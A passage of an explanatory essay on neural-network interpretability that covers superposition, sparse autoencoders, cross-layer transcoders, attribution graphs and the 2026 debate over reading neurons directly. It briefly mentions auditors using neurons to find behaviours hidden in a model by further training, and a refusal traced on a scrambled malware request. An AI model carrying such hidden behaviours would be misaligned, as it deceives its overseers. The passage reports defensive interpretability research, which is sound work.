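n₁ = P + ½Q and n₂ = ½P + Q.

Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. Yet the layer has a dimension for each feature, and the formula P = (4n₁ − 2n₂)/3 recovers P exactly, whatever the value of Q. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

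Some calculations also call for mixed neurons. One way to multiply x by y is to use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A network can approximate the two squares with neurons that respond to x + y and x − y, so each neuron responds to both inputs. In other cases, a neuron may only seem mixed because the researcher doesn't know the concept it responds to. A neuron that responds to whales and bats but not to fish or birds would look polysemantic to someone who had never heard of mammals.

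The remedy depends on the cause. If neurons merely mix a few features, researchers can separate the features by choosing new axes, one for each feature. This is impossible with superposition, because there are more features than axes.

### Three features in two dimensions

To find out whether networks ever use superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network receives n artificial features, compresses them into a smaller number of dimensions, and then tries to reproduce the originals:

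h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed vector h. Training penalises the squared difference between the input and the output, with a larger penalty for features the researchers marked as important. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When S is high, the features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent. Most real features are probably sparse, since any given sentence covers very few of the possible topics.

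Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, using directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. The product of each direction with itself is 1, and its product with either of the others is −½. WᵀW therefore has 1s on its diagonal and −½ everywhere else. With b = 0, the network gives these results:

| Input x | WᵀWx | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
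| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When a feature occurs alone, the network reproduces it exactly. The feature also contributes −½ to each of the other two outputs, but the ReLU sets these to zero. When two features occur together, each lowers the other's output by ½, so the network reproduces both at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel completely, and the output is the same as for an input with no features.

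This arrangement is useful only if features are rarely active at the same time. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the third's average value. The table compares the average squared error of the two arrangements, summed over the three features, assuming each feature is either 0 or 1 independently of the others.

| How often each feature occurs | Three features, 120 degrees apart | Two features stored, third guessed |
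|---|---|---|
| 5% of inputs | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.56 | 0.25 |

If each feature occurs in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in less than 1% of inputs, and superposition is about twelve times as accurate as dropping a feature. Dropping one is better when each feature occurs in half the inputs, because two or more then occur together half the time.

The trained networks followed the same pattern. With 20 features and five dimensions, a network stored only the five most important features when all 20 were always present. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the networks stored more of them, at first by giving pairs of features opposite directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this, because they could not remove the unwanted negative values. When 400 features were compressed into 30 dimensions, their directions often formed regular shapes, such as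 triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers suspected that such regular shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model.

Some of their networks could also compute the absolute values of features while those features were in superposition. They suggested from this that a real network may roughly imitate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. A language model's vectors have thousands of dimensions, enough for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Two features could therefore interfere far less than they do in the triangle.

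Training can produce superposition in the toy model, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Some researchers think earlier work misread the evidence for it.

### Why chips keep signals apart

The two numbers in the triangle's compressed vector are like two wires that carry three signals. If the first feature's direction lies along the first axis, an engineer who measured the second wire would find a positive voltage for the second feature, a negative voltage for the third and no voltage for the first.

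This would not work in a digital circuit, because two signals that coincide are each read back at half strength, which falls in the forbidden zone between 0 and 1. An adder must also be correct for every row of its truth table, including 1 + 1 + 1, where the triangle loses all three signals. Training only minimizes average error, so a network can fail on rare combinations without raising that error much.

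Chips do share wires. The 6502's data bus carries bytes to and from many parts of the processor, but control signals ensure that only one part drives the bus at a time. Because the bytes never add together, an engineer who knows the timing can still work out what each wire means.

### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by describing a layer's activations with many more numbers than the layer has dimensions, nearly all of them zero. If h is the layer's activation vector, the autoencoder computes

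z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), ĥ = Dz.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Researchers call D a dictionary. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term rewards an accurate copy of h, and the second penalises active features, which pushes training to use few of them. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Designers usually fix the length of each column of D, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D, without using fewer features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

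For the triangle, a good autoencoder would have three entries, one for each direction, and a feature that appears alone would activate only its own entry. This description uses three numbers instead of the original two, but each number has a meaning.

The penalty also makes features come out too weak, even when they are clearly present. Newer versions avoid this, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, autoencoders have recovered millions of features from large language models. Many of these features have a clearer meaning than individual neurons, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour. But this doesn't prove that the models use superposition, because the same methods can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

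### From features to a wiring diagram

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder describes the computation of an MLP block. It is trained to predict the block's output from its input through a wide layer of sparse features, so it can replace the block.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a model repeats the same feature in several layers, the transcoder can represent it once, which makes the circuits shorter. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

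They then trace one prompt at a time. They run the model on the prompt, record which features are active, and hold the attention weights at the values from that run, much as in the thought experiment from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also fix the model's internal scaling. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product. If the source feature s has activation aₛ, and the weight from it to the target feature t is wₛₜ, the effect is

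Aₛₜ = aₛ wₛₜ.

A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the target's total input. The target activates only when the sum of these contributions exceeds a threshold.

The resulting attribution graph connects the tokens in the prompt to the model's possible next tokens through the active features. It also contains error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts. This usually cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

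### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

The researchers manually sorted the graph's features by meaning into groups they call supernodes. The Dallas group activated a Texas group. The word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-naming groups then both activated a group that promotes the word "Austin".

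After choosing the groups, they tested this account on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features made the Texas features less active but hardly changed the capital-naming features, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the capital-naming features, the model gave words that weren't capitals. They also traced a similar prompt about Oakland and found its California features. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these California features, by inhibiting the former and activating the latter, the model answered "Sacramento".

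The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because the graph predicted a particular new answer. It doesn't show that the model relies on this step alone, and the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route. The researchers inhibited features by pushing them to negative values, which features never take in normal operation, so the size of an effect is less informative than its direction.

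Ameisen and colleagues also used the method to find an adder in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It combines several approximate rules in parallel, whereas the adder on a chip passes exact carries from column to column. For 36 + 59, they found two main sets of features. One set combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. The other estimates the size of the sum, with one feature for answers near 92. Together they lead to 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which is wrong only in the last digit.

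Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

Other researchers have checked and extended the results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that builds attribution graphs for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar two-step circuitry for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

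The computation needed to train cross-layer transcoders has limited their wider use. The number of parameters in a transcoder grows with the square of the model's depth, and Barez and colleagues report that training one for a model with nine billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor. They found only a few studies that have used the technique.

### The substitute is not the model

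An attribution graph describes the substitute, and critics can fairly ask how much it reveals about the original. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the substitute agreed with the model about the most likely next token on only half the test prompts. (They had left out the easiest prompts, which the model answered with high confidence.)

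They correct for this by calculating the transcoder's error at each layer for a given prompt and adding it to the graph as error nodes, which makes the substitute match the original exactly. But the match is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. The graph also doesn't explain the error nodes, so the researchers can't trace a path back past one. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request whose letters and capitals were scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

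Experiments on the original model provide a better answer. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the actual effect of ablating the first feature on the second. When the researchers made the same changes to the substitute and the original, the two responded in much the same way one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

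Merging repeated features can also make a graph misleading. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, which each cover one layer, showed a path through seven successive groups of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the feature layer by layer, it leaves out part of the mechanism.

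Ameisen and colleagues accept these errors partly because both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than individual neurons in their comparisons. Later findings by Arora and colleagues cast doubt on that result. Barez and colleagues note that most tests of accuracy have used small models and short texts similar to the training data, and in late 2026 they still listed the accuracy of cross-layer transcoders on large models as an open question.

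### Features that split

A dictionary has no natural size, and its features change as it grows. A small dictionary might have one feature for the word "bank", while a larger one has separate features for investment banks and river banks. Researchers call this feature splitting. It helps here because it separates two meanings, but it can also divide a useful concept into unwanted pieces.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature that simply promotes the word "during" should have been active on all twelve, but no feature was. Features also became less general as the transcoders grew.

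A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Someone who used the general feature to detect words that start with S would then miss "short" without any warning.

The usual reply is that researchers can group related features. In one graph, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered for the prompt was that the word starts with D, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as a unit. An engineer similarly ignores the differences between transistors when describing the gate they form, but can check the gate against a truth table. The feature groups depended on the researchers' judgment and on the prompt. Another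 prompt may activate different but related features, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalises.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none worked well enough. *ADAG* has since automated the whole sequence for the state-capital prompts. The program groups units by which parts of the input affect them and which outputs they affect, and a language model then describes each group. This removes much of the manual work and makes the groups easier to reproduce, but people still must choose the number of groups. Other researchers have proposed dictionaries with several levels, which can contain both a general feature and its more specific versions.

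### Different runs, different features

Engineers who trace the same chip correctly will produce the same netlist, but two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations may produce different features. Training starts from random numbers, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features stay the same when those numbers change.

Common features with a clear meaning usually reappear from one dictionary to another, as do broad families of related features, but rare or very specific features vary much more. It is therefore safer to claim that a model represents Texas than that it has one particular feature for Texan law. Researchers can train several dictionaries and keep what they share, but this takes several times the computation and could discard the rare features that someone looking for unusual behaviour needs.

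In theory, a dictionary can recover the features if their directions are close enough to right angles and few features are active at a time. When the directions overlap more, several combinations of features can produce the same activations, which is a reason to expect the problem. The triangle is an extreme case, since adding equal amounts of all three features leaves the compressed vector unchanged. Barez and colleagues think that substantial overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models, and advise researchers to treat a dictionary as one valid approximation instead of the true list of features.

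They also describe recent work in which researchers retrain the model together with its autoencoder and keep the features' directions at right angles. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but it changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who needs to understand the original model.

### Why attention goes where it does

The first attribution graphs held attention fixed, so they showed what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Earlier research on induction heads had explained this for small models, so in this respect the new method was a step backwards.

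Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied much of the missing part. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, and sparse autoencoders can describe each of these as a sum of features. If the features at position i have activations aₖ and directions fₖ, and those at position j have activations bₗ and directions gₗ, then the score is

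sᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aₖ bₗ fₖᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) gₗ + terms for biases and errors.

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers list the largest contributions first.

In the Aunt Sally example, earlier heads mark "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to do this in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop working. The induction head in a large model is therefore less like a single part than the one in a two-layer model.

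They also explained the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The first graph had shown only that the answer "B" came from the label "B" in the question. The new analysis found heads that attend to options with features for a correct answer, and attend to them more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer.

The method explains individual attention scores but does not fully explain how they compete. The softmax compares the scores for every position, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. To describe attention this way, Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders in their graphs with sparse autoencoders. As a result, the effects that pass through MLP blocks no longer add up in the same simple way, and an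 explanation of them may hold only for the prompt in question. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed how to include attention in cross-layer transcoders as an open problem.

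## The view that neurons are already the right parts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders break a network into parts learned by a second network. During 2026, several research groups argued that this step is often unnecessary because people can interpret the neurons of modern language models directly. Of all the positions in the field, this is the closest to reading a chip from its own transistors. Using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no error nodes, and everyone who examines the same model finds the same neurons. Most researchers had stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because each one seemed to mean too many things.

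### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues first studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with public weights. For example, the model has to continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like" and not "likes". Their benchmark has four kinds of sentence, some of which put a distracting noun between the subject and its verb. The score is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs to choose neurons and another 40 to test the choice.

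A circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has roughly 460,000 neurons, and the count of 200 includes the same neuron twice if it appears at two positions in the sentence. But the test ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues did the reverse with the indirect-object circuit, ablating only attention heads and leaving the MLPs running.

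Earlier comparisons had found that neurons gave much larger circuits than sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues made two changes that closed the gap. An MLP block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, and earlier work had used the entries of this output. The first change was to measure the neurons before the multiplication by W₂, as the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁). Each output entry is a weighted sum of every neuron in the layer. If one neuron is active when the subject is plural, W₂ spreads its value over all 4,096 output entries, and a researcher may need thousands of them to capture what was a single number one step earlier. Measuring the neurons before W₂ made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this works because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is also why Olah expected features to line up with neurons.

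The second change was in how they chose the neurons. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's importance from a gradient, the rate at which the score m changes as the neuron's activation v changes. For a sentence x and its counterpart x′ with the other verb form,

estimated importance = [v(x) − v(x′)] × ∂m/∂v.

A neuron with an activation of 3 on the plural sentence and 1 on the singular one, and a gradient of 0.4, would get an importance of 0.8. But the gradient changes between the two sentences. The usual solution is to average it over several steps from one sentence to the other, which is slow and gives noisy results in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, a method that calculates the gradient in a linear stand-in for the model, with the attention weights and other nonlinear steps held at their values for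 that sentence. RelP needs one calculation instead of ten and picks better neurons. The researchers use the stand-in only to help choose the circuit, which they then test in the original model.

These results also weaken the earlier finding by Ameisen and colleagues that transcoders do much better than neurons. Those researchers had picked neurons by how active they were and had not tried picking them by gradient.

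### Texas in 23 neurons

A small circuit can be faithful even if nobody knows what any of its neurons does. To see whether people could read one, Arora and colleagues repeated the state capitals experiment on the chat version of Llama. For the question about Dallas, their method found 257 important neurons. A language model had already written a short description of each neuron, and the researchers hand-picked 23 neurons whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, matching those that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

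They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Only the group for the word "state" left the top answer unchanged. By changing just one neuron, in layer 23, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 questions.

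Two different models, studied with different parts, gave the same six groups. This is impressive, but the researchers knew which groups to look for, and they set aside 234 of the 257 neurons. Some descriptions also fit only loosely. For example, one neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

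### The car and the dogs

Much of the influence of the idea of superposition comes from one circuit in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars, but the next layer seemed to spread the car feature over a set of neurons that mainly detected dogs. They interpreted this as a way to use fewer neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later neuron could detect a car from the pattern across the dog neurons, so the layer wouldn't need a separate neuron for cars.

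In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the discoverers, withdrew this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. If the network had stored the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to extract it, but Cammarata reports that "nothing reads that combination". Cammarata now thinks the dog neurons were making ordinary use of car parts. This was the only such circuit that Olah's team ever published, and Cammarata knows of no other.

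This is a good kind of argument because it depends on the wiring, not on what anyone calls a neuron. It removes the best-known example of superposition in a trained network, though it can't rule out others. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues still show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse and space is limited.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also now thinks that the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is responding to a V shape that both share. People can easily find a shared shape when they look for one, so the convincing test would be to show the neuron plain drawings of a V, as the curve-detector study did with curves.

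Most of the evidence comes from newly trained networks. In the original InceptionV1, people could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

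That experiment tests the theory directly, because the theory is that lack of room causes the packing. But someone has to judge whether the things that share a neuron are related, and a judge who expects them to be will find more relations. A readable new network also doesn't show that the old one was readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, a vision model older than InceptionV1, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits, so both results could be right.

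### How a neuron comes to mean several things

Cammarata accepts that some neurons respond to several things, but he attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and, as training goes on, comes to detect others that build on it. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers that look unrelated, but each step between them makes sense. He and his co-authors described the idea in 2021, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

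He also retrained the original InceptionV1, whose deep layers still come out messy, and tracked the least readable neurons he could find. They had spread to neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

If a network packs features wherever they don't interfere, knowing one of a neuron's jobs doesn't help a researcher find the others. If the jobs developed from one another, the researcher can start from one and look for related ones. In both cases, the weight between two such neurons still represents several connections, so a shared origin reduces the problem that Olah and colleagues described in 2020 but doesn't eliminate it.

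The explanation could also become too flexible, since enough small steps will connect almost any two things. Researchers can check it using copies of a model saved during training. If it is right, the intermediate steps should appear in the right order, and a researcher who has seen "iy" and "diy" should sometimes be able to predict what comes next.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's most quoted estimate is that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job. He estimates that another 7% have two related jobs and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

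Poles exist because recent language models use a slightly more complicated neuron than the one in the three-neuron adder. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a second sum u, and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

The gate works much like a ReLU. With g = 4 and u = −2, the activation is about −7.9. With g = −4 the gate is nearly closed, and the same u gives about 0.1. Because u can have either sign, an open gate can produce a large positive or a large negative activation, and these are the two poles. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the two poles push the model in opposite directions and may have different jobs.

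Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023 OpenAI researchers, including Cammarata, had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The same year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

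The models and tools have improved since then, but the question has also changed. To pass OpenAI's test, an explanation had to predict a neuron's activations with some precision. A neuron can have "one main job" and still fail that test badly if its weak activations follow no simple rule.

Cammarata is open about how much depends on such choices. One neuron in Qwen3-32B activates strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on text about other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether that is one job depends on how weak an activation one counts and on whether one treats ocean travel as a single subject. Some apparent second jobs also come from poor tools. A few of the Titanic neuron's odd activations came just before the word "boat", which a tool that used only earlier words had missed. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says he kept a number in the essay because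 early readers felt lost without one.

Weak activations were also the hardest part of the curve detectors to explain. If a network relies on its neurons' weak activations, a description of the strong ones leaves out part of the computation. Researchers can measure how much it leaves out.

### Removing the weak activations

Three weeks after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did so in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. (Tigges had also led the study of circuits in the Pythia models, and Cammarata is a co-author.) They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

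Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. Most of neurons' effect on the rest of the model therefore occurs when they are strongly active, with activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly answers the worry about weak activations, and it faintly resembles the way a digital gate does not respond to small voltages.

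A 2.9% rise in loss may be larger than it sounds. Large models improve so slowly that a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training, as Bushnaq (2024) pointed out about sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. If halving a model's training computation raised its loss by 2.9%, for instance, deleting the weak activations would do as much harm as halving that computation. Sparse autoencoders did far worse by this measure. Bushnaq estimated that inserting just one left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation.

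The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so weak activations could matter a great deal on a few rare inputs and still hardly change the average.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the finding holds in other models. The study took 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up.

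| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model thus needs about eighty times as many neurons for one token as the 6502 has transistors, so sparsity in this sense won't make a large model small enough to read neuron by neuron. The number alone wouldn't deter a chip engineer, though, since nobody reads a processor one transistor at a time.

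The study makes two more criticisms of the original test. First, Tigges and colleagues left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Second, the router may partly explain why the neurons look so clean. An expert's neurons seem selective partly because they receive only the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

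### Descriptions written by AI agents

Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's job by its connections. They traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used the result. Activations with similar connections form a "mode". A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They add that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

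AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. To test the descriptions, the researchers gave them to another model. Using only a neuron's description, that model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text makes this fairly easy, because almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random ones. A description has to be better than that to predict whether the neuron also fires for Utah, or for Denver when the text never names the state. An accuracy of 95% is also less useful than it sounds when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 50 of 10,000 passages, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The model will flag about 48 passages correctly and about 498 wrongly.

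Two other tests were more demanding. In one, the model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers ablated the neuron, substituted the predicted values and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the other, the model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Writing such a passage requires knowing what drives the neuron, so the descriptions can't just be loose summaries of the examples the agents had seen. However, they still describe only the strong activations, and even there more than a quarter of the repairable damage remained.

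### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at how a neuron's firing affects the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the Gospels. It is plainly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but both times it raises the score of "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is John's. "John" doesn't appear in an automatic description of when the neuron fires.

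Chip engineers take for granted that a signal can have several causes but one meaning. An OR gate may turn on because of a reset button or a power failure, and the parts after it receive only the signal that one of them happened. If a neuron works the same way, someone reading its outgoing weights needs only one meaning for it, however many things activate it.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced a few months earlier in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer affects the words the model is ready to produce, averaged over many positions in many texts. Applying it to the fixed vector that a neuron adds gives a list of words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases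 Shone and Dunlap sampled.

The figure covers only what the lens can detect. Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens to find concepts that a model could put into words, and they think a much larger amount of automatic processing lies beneath these. A neuron that contributes "John" together with something that has no name would therefore look clean to the lens. The lens is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average, and they propose a version that mostly discards those positions.

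Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Someone tracing a circuit can therefore compare neurons in early and late layers without translating between them.

Facts were less tidy, because making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but readable. Still, checking or removing a fact requires finding all the neurons that help recall it, and the many overlapping circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 suggest this may be hard.

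*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. These results support the neurons' labels, because a wrongly labelled neuron would be unlikely to help with any of these tasks.

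### From readable neurons to readable circuits

Cammarata's essay attracted extravagant praise and some blunt criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture.

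Hilton's 0.01% is about how much of a model's computation anyone can explain, and Cammarata's 90% is about how many neurons have a recognisable main job, so they are compatible. We could label every neuron correctly and still have explained very little, as Jonas and Kording found with the transistors of the 6502. A neuron's label is more informative than a transistor's, because "Texas" is a meaningful variable, unlike "switch". But if each label is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, an explanation that needs ten labels will have all ten right only about a third of the time.

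The connections between neurons are even harder to trace. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons in their grammar circuit and needed about 100,000 connections between them to keep just over 80% of the behaviour, even though choosing between "like" and "likes" is about as simple a task as a language model has. Cammarata concedes that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter, and he and his colleagues had promised technical results when the report appeared. The paper by Tigges and colleagues, which followed in November, traces the connections around individual neurons, a much smaller job than tracing a whole behaviour.

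In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. That would explain why the neurons might be easier to read than the wiring. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create more interference than the network could correct. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons writing to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. A later neuron that responds to "Texas" in the stream will also pick up a little of what unrelated neurons have written there, even if every neuron has a single clear function.

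## The view that the weights should be split into mechanisms

Neurons and features both describe activations, which correspond to the voltages on a chip. An engineer who wants to know how an adder works looks mainly at its transistors and wires, which stay the same whatever numbers it adds. Some researchers think interpretability should likewise take apart the weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls a model's activations its "thoughts" and its parameters "neural code", and argues that reading the thoughts doesn't explain the computation that produced them.

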